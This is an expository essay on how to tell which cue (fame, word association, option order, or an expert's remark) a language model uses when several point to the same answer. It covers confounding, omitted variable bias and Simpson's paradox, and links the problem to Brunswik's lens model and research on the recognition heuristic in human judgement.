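# Which cue does a model use? Correlational and causal evidence when several cues point to the same answer

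## Cues, their validity and their use

When asked "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", a language model will usually answer, correctly, that the Nile is. The Nile runs for about 6,650 kilometres and the Danube for about 2,850. A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and several things in that text or in the question could have led it to the right answer. It may have learned both lengths and compare them. It may rely on the Nile being more famous, since famous rivers tend to be long. It may connect "Nile" with "longest" because writers often use the two words near each other, without using any figure. Or it may tend to choose the last option it reads, which here is the Nile.

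When a model has more than one way to reach the right answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one it used. A model that names the correct disease may have worked from the symptoms or from a line in the prompt (the text that the user gives it) in which a doctor had already named the disease. Questions about which of two rivers is longer make a convenient test case. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave ten models comparisons of this kind, partly because each has a single correct answer and partly because a researcher can also ask for the two lengths separately to find out what the model has stored.

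### Cue, validity and use

A cue is a feature of a question or its context that points towards one of the possible answers. Fame points to the Nile, and so does the association with "longest". Order is also a cue once the position that counts is specified, so "named first" points to the Danube. A sentence in the prompt reporting that a geographer chose the Danube would also be a cue. The river lengths stored in the model count as its knowledge and not as a cue, because they belong to the model rather than the question.

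A question is an aligned item for a cue when the cue favours the correct answer, and a misaligned item when it favours a wrong one. The same question can be aligned for one cue and misaligned for another. "The Danube or the Nile?" is aligned for fame and misaligned for "named first", and swapping the two names makes it aligned for both. Misaligned items for association are also easy to find. Lehmann and colleagues measured association with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together. By that measure, the Mystic River is closer to words like "longest" than the Bega River is, although the Bega is longer (256 kilometres, compared with 113).

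Cue validity is how often a cue points to the correct answer over a set of questions. With two options, a validity of 50% is no better than guessing. Lehmann and colleagues measured fame by page views and found that the more famous river was the longer one in 61% of their pairs, while association picked the longer river in 54%. For countries and their populations, both cues were right 68% of the time. For chemical elements and their atomic numbers, fame was right only 24% of the time, because the familiar elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are mostly light. Fame is still informative there if one chooses the less famous element. Validity therefore depends on the cue and the set of questions, but not on the model. These percentages are the same for all ten models because they are calculated without using any model's answers.

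Cue use is a property of the model, defined as the change in its answers caused by changing the cue while all else stays fixed. In his work on human perception, the psychologist Egon Brunswik made much the same distinction between how good a cue is and how much people rely on it.

A model can ignore a valid cue or use one that has no validity. Suppose a model retrieves the lengths of two rivers, 6,650 and 2,850, and picks the larger number. Fame is then a valid cue that the model does not use, because the answer would be the same if the Nile were obscure and the model could still retrieve its length. Order, in contrast, can affect answers without being valid. Lehmann and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so the longer river came first exactly half the time and order had no validity. Yet order had the largest effect on accuracy of the three cues they studied, in every model.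 When the models gave a figure for each entity separately, those figures ranked the pairs correctly more often than the models' direct answers did. This shows that a model can have good information and still base its answer on something else. These were fairly small models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the gap should not be assumed to hold for the strongest current models.

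Cues overlap when they point to the same answer more often than chance. Highly valid cues must overlap to some extent. If two cues are each right on 90% of questions, each is wrong on 10%, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 80%. Weak cues need not overlap, but they may do so for other reasons. For example, being the highest mountain makes Mount Everest famous and also leads writers to call it the highest.

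Fame can also overlap with what the model knows. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 entities from each of three tiers of popularity and measured recall, roughly the share of the facts about an entity that a model produces. GPT-5.4's recall was 0.34 in the low and middle tiers and 0.47 in the top one, although a somewhat smaller share of what it produced about the popular entities was correct (0.62, against 0.69 in the lowest tier). Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09 in all three tiers. A model like GPT-5.4 is therefore more likely to know the length of a famous river than that of an obscure one. There is much less evidence of this overlap for a model like Llama 4 Scout, so a researcher would have to check which kind of model they are studying.

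### Observing a cue and setting it

Two probabilities can describe how a cue bears on a model's answer. P(answer | cue) is the probability that the model gives an answer on questions where the cue happens to be present, while P(answer | do(cue)) is the probability that it gives that answer when someone intervenes to insert the cue. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who calls observation "seeing" and intervention "doing" in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

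The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a worked example in which eating a banana predicts a migraine but does not cause one. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine. In 100 days, she has the deficiency on 20 and eats a banana on 18 of those. She also eats a banana on 8 of the other 80 days, which makes 26 banana days in total. She gets a migraine on 90% of the days with the deficiency and 10% of the days without it. She therefore gets a migraine on about 17 of the 26 banana days, or 65%, compared with 12% of the days without a banana.

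If a coin toss decides each morning whether Cheryl eats a banana, the banana no longer carries any information about her potassium, and her chance of a migraine is 26% whether she eats one or not. P(migraine | banana) is 0.65, while P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26. Observation gives a difference of 53 percentage points between banana days and other days, but intervention gives the banana's true effect, which is zero.

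Length can play the part of the potassium in the river question. The Nile's length helped to make it famous, and it also led people to write the length down in texts from which a model could learn it. If the model works only from the stored lengths, it will still choose the more famous river more often than not, simply because the more famous river is more often the longer one. Fame would then predict the answer without having any influence on it, like the banana. If the model does go by fame, the observed pattern may look just the same. Cue use is the quantity that separates the two cases, and in this notation it is

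P(answer | do(cue)) − P(answer | do(no cue)).

Observing a cue and setting it give different results when something else that affects the answer tends to come with the cue and nobody has held it fixed. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states the usual condition, that the two quantities differ whenever the cue and the outcome have common causes that the researcher has not controlled for. More data of the same kind will not help, because even a million river questions would only give a very precise estimate of P(answer | cue), which is the wrong quantity.

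The two probabilities agree when whatever decides the cue is unrelated to anything else that affects the answer. In a randomised medical trial, for example, a coin toss decides who takes the drug, so the patient's income or education cannot. Order is easy to treat in this way, since a researcher can toss a coin for each question or ask every question both ways round. Fame is much harder, because an experimenter cannot change how famous the Nile is, and replacing it in the question with an obscure river changes the correct length as well as the fame. Even without an intervention, the two probabilities agree within groups of cases that are alike in the right set of other variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The difficulty is knowing which variables those are and having measured them.

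### Odds, log-odds and the risk ratio

Log-odds are sometimes a better scale than percentages for measuring an effect on a model's answers. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, of being right. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 20% has log-odds of about −1.39.

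Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a cue that raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 80% cannot raise another's by the same 30 points from 80%. Log-odds have no such limit. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds. It then raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, from 80% to about 94% (odds of 16 to 1), or from 94% to about 98.5% (64 to 1). The cue seems weaker at each step when measured in percentage points, although its effect on the log-odds is constant.

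The risk ratio is a simpler measure, borrowed from epidemiology. For a cue it is

accuracy on aligned items ÷ accuracy on misaligned items.

A value of 1 means accuracy is the same on both, and a value above 1 means the model does better when the cue favours the correct answer. A value below 1 means the model does worse on these aligned items, which happens if the cue is "named first" and the model leans towards the option named second.

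The size of a risk ratio depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. If accuracy on misaligned items is p₀ and the aligned items are higher by Δ, the ratio is 1 + Δ/p₀, so the same gain looks bigger for a weaker model. A model that already gets 80% of misaligned items right can never show a risk ratio above 1.25, however strongly it responds to the cue. Lehmann and colleagues warn for this reason against comparing risk ratios between models. Two invented models, each 20 points better on aligned items, show how much hangs on the choice of scale:

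| | Accuracy, misaligned items | Accuracy, aligned items | Difference | Risk ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| Stronger model | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 1.29 | 1.35 |

The cue matters more in the weaker model by the risk ratio, more in the stronger model by log-odds, and equally in both in percentage points. None of the three scales is correct in general, so anyone who claims that one effect is larger than another, or that two effects add up, has to name the scale.

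These measures also can't turn observational evidence into causal evidence. A risk ratio of 1.5 for fame compares two groups of questions, and it measures the use of fame only if the groups differ in nothing else that affects the answers.

### Why it matters which cue a model uses

Whether a model uses stored facts or one of the cues affects its answer only when they favour different answers. For example, the Thames is far more famous in English than the Irtysh, a Siberian river more than ten times as long. Asked which is longer, a model that compares stored lengths will choose the Irtysh and a model that goes by fame will choose the Thames, though both may have had perfect scores on questions like the one about the Danube and the Nile.

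New questions can separate the cues on many items. Always picking the more famous option would give the right answer on 68% of the country comparisons that Lehmann and colleagues assembled, but on 24% of their comparisons between elements. Pearl argues more generally that we cannot expect a machine trained in one environment to do well in another unless we know what has changed, and that associations in the old data do not identify which mechanisms the change will affect. A good score on a test where fame and length mostly agree is therefore weak grounds for trusting the model where they disagree.

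The remedy also depends on the cue. Lehmann and colleagues tested two mid-sized models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, whose separate figures ranked the pairs better than those of much larger models, but whose direct comparisons were worse. Teaching these two models more lengths would probably not have helped them much, because they were not making good use of the figures they had.

Finally, whoever writes the prompt controls some cues, such as the order of two options or a sentence saying that an expert prefers one of them. If a model uses these cues, the writer can push it towards a particular answer without changing the facts of the question. A test in which the experts were always right would not reveal this vulnerability.

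## Why high accuracy on aligned items does not show that the cue is used

A test in which the expert is always right contains only aligned items. If a model answers 95% of them correctly, its accuracy is high when the cue favours the correct answer, but its accuracy when the cue favours a wrong answer has not been measured. A model that copies the expert would do well on such a test, but so would a model that knows the subject and ignores the expert. Only misaligned items can distinguish the two, because the copier would get them wrong, while a model with perfect knowledge of the subject would still get them all right.

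Comparing accuracy on aligned and misaligned items gives better evidence that a model uses the cue than accuracy on aligned items alone. For example, accuracy might be 74% on aligned items and 34% on misaligned ones. A model that answered every question correctly would show no such gap. However, the gap could also come from some other difference between the two groups of questions.

Showing that a cue is enough to answer most of the questions in a dataset does not show that models rely on it, though readers sometimes draw that conclusion. In natural language inference, for example, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a context. Models that see only the second sentence can score well on some of these datasets, because its wording hints at the answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether models that see both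 were ignoring the context. It edited contexts to create items that the partial-input models were bound to get wrong, and the full models got most of them right. The hints in the wording had high validity, so the full models might have relied on them alone, but they could evidently use the context as well.

Lehmann and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they had models compare rivers, cities and other entities. They checked each answer against the model's own figures and against a simple statistical predictor that used only the cues of fame, association and order. The models were almost always correct when the figures and the predictor both pointed to the model's answer. Accuracy is highest on these questions, but it cannot show whether the figures or the cues produced the answer.

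### A gap that comes from another cue

Suppose a set of questions contains two cues, A and B, and a model uses only B. A could be the fame of a river and B a remark in the prompt that recommends one of the two rivers. The model is right on 90% of the questions where B is aligned and on 10% of those where B is misaligned, whichever answer A favours. The cues overlap: B is aligned on 80% of the items where A is aligned, but on only 30% of the items where A is misaligned. With 100 items of each kind, the results are:

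| | B aligned | B misaligned | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A aligned | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 2 of 20 right (10%) | 74% |
| A misaligned | 27 of 30 right (90%) | 7 of 70 right (10%) | 34% |

Someone who recorded only cue A would see the last column. Accuracy is 40 points higher when A is aligned, and the risk ratio is about 2.2, even though A has no effect on the model's answers. A significance test would not reveal this, because the difference in accuracy is real and more than six times its standard error.

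The gap disappears when B is held fixed. The model is right 90% of the time when B is aligned and 10% of the time when it is not, whether or not A is aligned. Reversing A on every question while leaving B unchanged would not change any of the model's answers.

### How large the distortion is

A short calculation gives the size of the error in general. Suppose that the effects of the two cues on accuracy add up. Accuracy is then c when neither cue is aligned, an aligned A adds a, and an aligned B adds b. Write q₁ for the share of A-aligned items on which B is also aligned, and q₀ for the corresponding share of A-misaligned items. Then

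accuracy on A-aligned items = c + a + b × q₁

accuracy on A-misaligned items = c + b × q₀

and subtracting one from the other gives

**apparent effect of A = a + b × (q₁ − q₀).**

In the example, a is 0, b is 0.8 and q₁ − q₀ is 0.5, which gives the observed 0.4. Statisticians call the extra term omitted variable bias. It is zero if B has no effect on accuracy, or if B is aligned equally often in the two groups.

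If several other things affect accuracy, each adds its own term to the equation. If B matters more when A is aligned than when it is not, the same equation still holds, but a and b have different meanings. a is the average effect of A over the mix of B values in the A-misaligned items, and b is the effect of B among the A-aligned items.

The formula can be useful even to someone who has not measured B. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a common informal practice called "signing the bias", in which researchers reason about the direction of each of the bias's two parts. If B probably helps accuracy and is probably aligned more often when A is, the bias is probably positive, which would mean the observed gap overstates the effect of A.

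The size of the gap also limits what could have produced it. Neither b nor q₁ − q₀ can exceed 1, so a single rival that produces a 40-point gap alone must change accuracy by at least 40 points and be at least 40 points more common on the A-aligned items. A large gap is therefore harder to attribute to rivals than a small one, although several weaker rivals could still produce it together.

Frequent agreement between two cues does not by itself create a false gap. If two cues are each right on 90% of two-option questions and make their errors independently, they point to the same answer on 82% of the questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). But B is aligned on 90% of the items whether A is aligned or not, so q₁ − q₀ is zero and B does not distort the comparison. B does distort it when the cues tend to be wrong on the same questions.

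### Hidden use

The bias can also be negative and can hide a cue that the model uses. Suppose each prompt in a quiz about common misconceptions quotes an expert, who is mostly right where the popular answer is wrong and mostly wrong where the popular answer is right. A model's accuracy is 30% when neither cue is aligned. An aligned expert adds 20 points and an aligned popular answer adds 40, so accuracy is 50% when only the expert is aligned, 70% when only the popular answer is aligned, and 90% when both are.

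Now let the popular answer be correct on 25% of the questions where the expert is right and on 75% of the questions where the expert is wrong. The difference is −0.5, and the apparent effect of the expert is

0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.

Accuracy is 60% whether the expert is right or wrong. Concluding from these two figures alone that the model ignores the expert would misjudge the expert's effect by 20 points.

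The philosopher Nancy Cartwright described a case with the same structure. Smoking causes heart disease, but smokers could still have less of it than non-smokers if they exercised much more and exercise protected the heart more than smoking damaged it. Neither the presence nor the absence of a correlation is enough to show whether one thing causes another.

A test can also miss a model's dependence on a cue for the simpler reason that the cue never points to a wrong answer in the test. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on questions with an added annotation that marked one of the options. The researchers varied how often the annotation marked the correct option, but always trained the model towards the correct answer. Models trained with annotations that were always right later followed misleading ones almost every time. Their accuracy without annotations still stayed high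 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, so a standard test without annotations would not have revealed the problem. Such a test would have revealed it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy without annotations fell to between 32% and 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose training annotations were right only half the time. The two tasks also differed in their training recipe and in the form of the annotation, so the study could not establish why accuracy without annotations fell on only one of them.

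### Simpson's paradox

Both invented examples are cases of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. The 40-point gap for cue A disappeared when the items were divided by B, and dividing the misconception quiz by the popular answer would reveal a 20-point effect that was absent from the totals.

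The statistician Edward Simpson's own example, from 1951, has the second pattern. Half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated ones, so the treatment seemed to have no effect. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women recovered less often than men and made up a larger share of the treated patients (27 of 40) than of the untreated ones (5 of 12).

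A complete reversal is possible too. In this invented case, an aligned cue A raises accuracy by 10 points whatever B does:

| | A aligned | A misaligned | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B aligned | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 64 of 80 right (80%) | +10 points |
| B misaligned | 24 of 80 right (30%) | 4 of 20 right (20%) | +10 points |
| All items | 42 of 100 right (42%) | 68 of 100 right (68%) | −26 points |

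The totals make cue A look harmful even though it helps, because most A-aligned items come from the difficult row, where B is misaligned, and most A-misaligned items come from the easy row. The formula gives the same result: 0.1 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.26.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. However, question sets are not random tables, and a gap can mislead without reversing. If a cue's true effect is 5 points and the totals show 25, the direction is right but the estimate is five times too large.

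No reversal can occur if B is aligned equally often in both groups, and researchers can arrange this by selecting a balanced subset of the questions. The choice of scale still matters. Suppose that B is aligned on half the items in each group, and that an aligned A multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. Accuracy then rises from 80% to 94% where B is aligned and from 20% to 50% where B is not. The log-odds rise by 1.39 in each half, but by only 0.95 over all items, where accuracy rises from 50% to 72%. Percentage points avoid this problem because, with equal mixes, the overall difference is the average of the differences in the two halves.

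Dividing the data by a third variable is not always right either. Suppose that an expert's remark changes the reasoning a model writes out, and that this reasoning determines its answer. Among answers with the same reasoning, the remark would seem to make no difference, even though it affected the answers by changing the reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the figures can be identical whether the third variable is a common cause or a step between cause and effect. Deciding whether to divide by it therefore requires some knowledge of how the variables influence each other.

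### Other things that produce a gap

Cue B could be anything that affects accuracy and is more common on aligned items. Four candidates come up repeatedly in research on language models.

Accuracy that rises with one cue may be due to another cue correlated with it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned the entities in a question and its answer. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of documents mentioning both entities rose from 10 to 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents mentioning just one of the two, which is roughly a measure of fame. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer correlated with accuracy. The correlation with fame was therefore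 apparently due to joint mentions. This evidence is not conclusive, because models do poorly on nearly all such questions, which leaves little variation for fame to explain. Similarly, *LMEnt* (2025) found that joint mentions of the subject and the answer tracked models' accuracy more closely than the subject's page views did.

A model may know more about famous entities and answer from that knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. LLaMA-3-8B recalled the correct fact for 5% of the questions in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both recalled more about popular entities than about obscure ones. The share of DeepSeek's output that was correct was also higher for popular entities (0.48) than for obscure ones (0.37).

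Better recall of facts about famous rivers does not by itself create a gap between aligned and misaligned items, because every pair contains a more famous and a less famous river. The model must also recall more about the pairs in which the more famous river is the longer one. This is plausible, because writers have more reason to mention a river's length when the river is famous for it. Suppose a model recalls both lengths on 70% of aligned items and 40% of misaligned ones, answers correctly whenever it does, and otherwise picks at random. It will be right on 85% of the aligned items and 70% of the misaligned ones, a gap of 15 points, even though fame has no influence on its answers.

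Knowledge can also be mistaken for use of a cue when a model succeeds with part of the question missing. Models can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, and researchers tend to treat this as proof of a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other items do not break down easily, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question. *BenchMarker* therefore also asked models to guess the missing question, and counted a shortcut only when a model chose the right option but guessed the wrong question.

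**Easier items.** A loose cue like fame is more likely to pick out the longer river when one river is much longer than the other. Aligned items therefore tend to have wider differences in length, which makes them easier for a model that compares rough estimates of length. A model that puts the Nile at 5,000 kilometres and the Danube at 3,000 has both figures wrong but still gives the right answer. Lehmann and colleagues found that the size of the difference matters most in larger models. They compared answers that followed a model's own figures with answers that followed the cues instead. The gap between the model's two figures was wider in the first group by only 0.04 standard deviations in models with about a billion parameters, but by 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter models.

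Kandpal and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own data, since questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder. They measured how well people answered the same kind of question and found that human accuracy was highest where the documents were fewest. This is evidence against the idea that these questions are harder for everyone. It is weaker evidence about whether they are harder for a model, because the people had the relevant text in front of them and the models had to answer from memory.

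**A preference for one position.** Some models favour the first or last option regardless of its content. Suppose the more famous river comes first in 70% of a quiz's questions. The correct answer then comes first on 70% of aligned items and 30% of misaligned items, so a model that always chooses the first option will score 70% and 30% without using fame at all. This gives a larger risk ratio than in the main example.

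Such preferences vary greatly in strength, even within one model. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made almost all models less sensitive to the position of the correct option. Adding worked examples made some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, more sensitive, but had little effect on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Researchers therefore have to check for the preference with the study's own prompt.

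Asking each question in both orders, as Lehmann and colleagues did, prevents this false gap, but a strong preference can still hide the effect of another cue. A model that always takes the first option will score exactly 50% in a balanced test, whatever other cues might have influenced it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a milder example, in which models chose between texts written by people and by language models. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, order determined its choice on 72% of the items. On the remaining items it preferred the machine-written text 83% of the time, but over all trials the figure was only 63%.

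### Do the errors reveal the cue?

Correct answers look the same whatever produced them, so mistakes might tell us more. If the famous river is the shorter one and the model chooses it anyway, fame seems to be the reason. Research comparing models gives some support to this use of mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of models by their overlapping mistakes, and cites an earlier argument that systems with similar internal mechanisms make similar errors.

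With two options, however, every error on a misaligned item agrees with the cue, because the cue favours the only wrong answer. This is true even if the model misremembered a length, misread the question or chose at random. No error on an aligned item can agree with the cue, because there the cue favours the right answer. In the main example, the model makes 66 errors on the 100 A-misaligned items and 26 on the 100 A-aligned items. So 66 of its 92 errors, or 72%, agree with the cue, even though the cue has no effect on the model.

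The error rate on misaligned items, 66%, has to be compared with the error rate on aligned items, 26%. The 40-point difference equals the accuracy gap, so counting errors instead of correct answers adds no information. Either way, the comparison must be between items that match in everything else that affects accuracy. Among items with the same value of B, the error rates are equal, so none of the difference can be attributed to A.

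More options make errors only somewhat more informative. Goel and colleagues calculate how often two unrelated models would give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, if each spread its errors evenly. With k options the probability is 1/(k − 1), which is 1 for two options and one third for four. The same baseline applies to a cue that favours one of the wrong options. If a model chooses that option in 60% of its errors on four-option questions, the rate is well above one third and worth investigating.

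Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and the cue may favour one that would attract a model anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, pairs of models from different companies typically gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Models can agree in this way because a wrong option is plausible or because they share training data, and a model may agree with a cue for the same reasons.

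Some errors also persist when the suspected cue changes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) repeatedly gave twelve models the same questions with the options in different orders. Depending on the model, between 12% and 27% of the questions received the same wrong answer every time. Someone who saw only one ordering could still have taken these errors as signs of a preference for a position.

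The best comparison for an error is the answer that the same model gives to the same question without the cue. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit of prompts that attribute a wrong answer to some source, makes this comparison. The raw rate at which models choose the suggested answer includes questions that they would have got wrong anyway. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without a suggestion, and in 12 of its 30 errors it chooses the option that the prompt will later suggest. With the suggestion, it chooses that option on the same 12 questions and on 8 that it had answered correctly. The raw rate is 20%, but the suggestion has changed only 8 of the 70 correct answers, or about 11%. The audit also reports this second rate, which counts only questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

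### What the correlation is good for

A two-sided finding does predict performance on similar questions. In the main example, someone who knows only whether A is aligned should expect the model to be right 74% of the time if it is and 34% if it is misaligned. This may be enough to decide which answers a person should check. Lehmann and colleagues similarly got useful predictions from cues. Their statistical predictor, which had no access to the models' figures, correctly predicted between 59% and 70% of each model's choices on average. For the smallest models, it did better than the models' own figures.

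A's alignment predicts the model's accuracy only as long as the cues keep overlapping in the same way. If B is aligned on 55% of the items in a new set of questions, both where A is aligned and where it is not, the same model's accuracy will be 54% in both groups, and A will no longer predict it.

A correlation can also suggest which cues deserve an experiment. Kandpal and colleagues started from the correlation between accuracy and the number of relevant documents, and acknowledged that other differences between the questions might explain it. To test this, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had had few. This is good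 evidence that the documents cause the model to know the answers. It does not show whether a model treats an entity's fame as a reason to choose it, because deleting the documents removes the knowledge along with the fame.

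## The same problem in studies of human judgement

The effects of fame and knowledge are hard to separate in people too. Someone who has heard of a city is also more likely to know that it has an airport or a large university, so a person who picks it as the larger of two may be relying on recognising the name or on those facts. Psychologists argued over this task years before Lehmann and colleagues gave language models a similar one. Their argument grew out of a question Egon Brunswik raised in the 1940s and 1950s about how to study people's judgements when the cues are correlated.

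### Brunswik's lens model

Brunswik considered people who have to judge something they cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature and rainfall. Each cue is a fallible guide. The Brunswik Society (2025) compares the cues to a lens through which the person views what is being judged.

The lens has two sides, each with its own weights. With two cues, x₁ and x₂, one can write them as

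outcome = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + error

judgement = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + error.

The w weights measure cue validity, which is how the cues relate to the weather, and they would be the same if nobody were forecasting it. The forecaster may rely on temperature even where rainfall is the better guide, so cue use needs its own weights. The v weights, which relate the cues to the forecaster's judgement, measure cue use only if they capture how changing a cue would change that judgement.

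When cues are correlated, a forecaster can be accurate even if the weights they give the cues are completely different from the weights that predict the weather. Suppose the weather depends only on x₁ and the forecasts only on x₂, with no error in either. If the cues correlate at 0.8, the forecasts will also correlate with the weather at 0.8.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) argued that experimenters should sample situations from a person's surroundings, much as a pollster samples people, rather than solve the problem by inventing cases in which the cues no longer go together. He called this approach representative design. The Brunswik Society (2022) quotes his reason, which is that only such a sample includes both a cue's successes and its occasional major failures, and lets the researcher generalise to the surroundings as a whole.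 In a study published in 1944, Brunswik had a student estimate the sizes of objects encountered during ordinary days. Hoffrage and Hertwig contrast this with a laboratory study of vision in which the experimenter controlled the objects' size, distance and colour, and whether the participant looked with one eye or two.

Separating the cues also creates cases that people rarely or never meet, and they may judge these differently from familiar ones. In ordinary life one cue can stand in for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. This works only if the cues are correlated.

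A natural sample contains few cases in which the cues disagree. If two yes-or-no cues agree on 90% of days, only 10 days in 100 show which one the forecaster follows. A natural sample is suitable for measuring how well a person's judgements work in daily life. To find out which cue changes those judgements, an experimenter needs enough cases in which one cue changes without the other, and may have to create them.

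### Predicting a judge without describing one

Researchers who keep to natural samples can try to recover the v weights by regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's decisions. Correlated cues make these weights unstable. For two cues that each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of either weight is approximately

s / √(n(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of cases, ρ is the correlation between the cues, and s is the spread of the judgements around the formula.

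Suppose a doctor rates the severity of 50 patients' illness from two test results, with true weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and a residual standard deviation of 0.5. If the tests are uncorrelated, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.07. If they correlate at 0.9, that standard error rises to 0.16, and when one estimate is too high, the other is usually too low. The standard error is still only 0.07 for the sum of the weights, but it is 0.32 for their difference. Another 50 patients could easily give weights of 0.2 and 0.4, which would reverse the apparent importance of the two tests but predict the doctor's ratings about as well.

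Data from enough patients would determine how the weight divides between the two tests. But more data would not remove confounding by a third cue that the regression leaves out, because the confounding formula in the previous section applies at any sample size.

Even stable weights may reveal little about how the judge reaches a decision. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discussed clinicians who use symptoms, test scores and laboratory results to reach a diagnosis or a recommendation. Hoffman thought that researchers could rigorously study the process in between, but called a formula fitted to the decisions "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula and a clinician can reach the same answers in different ways.

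Suppose a doctor looks at only the first of three symptoms, while a formula follows the majority of the three. All three symptoms agree in 70% of patients, and in the other 30% each symptom is equally likely to be the one that disagrees with the other two. The first symptom therefore disagrees with the majority in only 10% of patients, so the formula predicts the doctor's decision 90% of the time, even though two of its three symptoms have no influence on the doctor.

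Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that the choice of weights often matters little for predicting outcomes, as long as each weight has the right sign. Linear formulas with random weights did better than human judges, and formulas with equal weights did better still. According to Dawes's *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, random weights with the right signs also beat formulas fitted to the judges' own decisions. Dawes later called formulas with random or equal weights "improper" linear models in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979).

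A calculation with two cues shows why the weights matter less when the cues are correlated. One formula weights the first and second cues 3:1, another 1:3, and a third 1:1.

| Correlation between the cues | Correlation between the predictions of 3:1 and 1:3 | Correlation between the predictions of 3:1 and 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A formula with the wrong weights can fit almost as well as one with the right weights. Such a formula is still useful for prediction, but its good fit is weak evidence of which cue a judge uses.

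### The recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, proposed a much simpler account of some judgements. On this account, a person who recognises only one of two cities infers that it is larger, and nothing else they know about it can reverse the choice. Psychologists call such a rule noncompensatory. This is a stronger claim than that people use recognition as a cue, because someone who weighed recognition against other facts would also be using it.

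In the main experiment, 22 students at the University of Chicago compared the largest German cities in every possible pair (300 or 435 pairs per student) and marked the names they recognised. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, with individual rates between 73% and 100%. Researchers call this percentage the adherence rate.

A second experiment gave 21 students a reason to choose the city they did not recognise. They learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a major-league football team, and that cities with teams were larger than cities without them in 78% of pairs. In the critical pairs, the student recognised one city, had learned that it had no team, and had never heard of the other. The unrecognised city was larger in half of these pairs, so that a student who knew the right answers would choose the recognised city only half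 the time. The students still chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases (92%).

However, the football information was a weak reason for choosing the unknown city. By the experimenters' figures, that city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. If it had one, it was larger with probability 0.78, and if not, the football information favoured neither city. On this information alone, the probability that it was larger was therefore 5/22 × 0.78 + 17/22 × 0.5, or about 0.56. A student who believed that recognised cities are larger four times out of five, and combined this with the football information as an independent cue, would still have favoured the recognised city by about 3 to 1. One would expect the 92% whether or not the students took the football teams into account.

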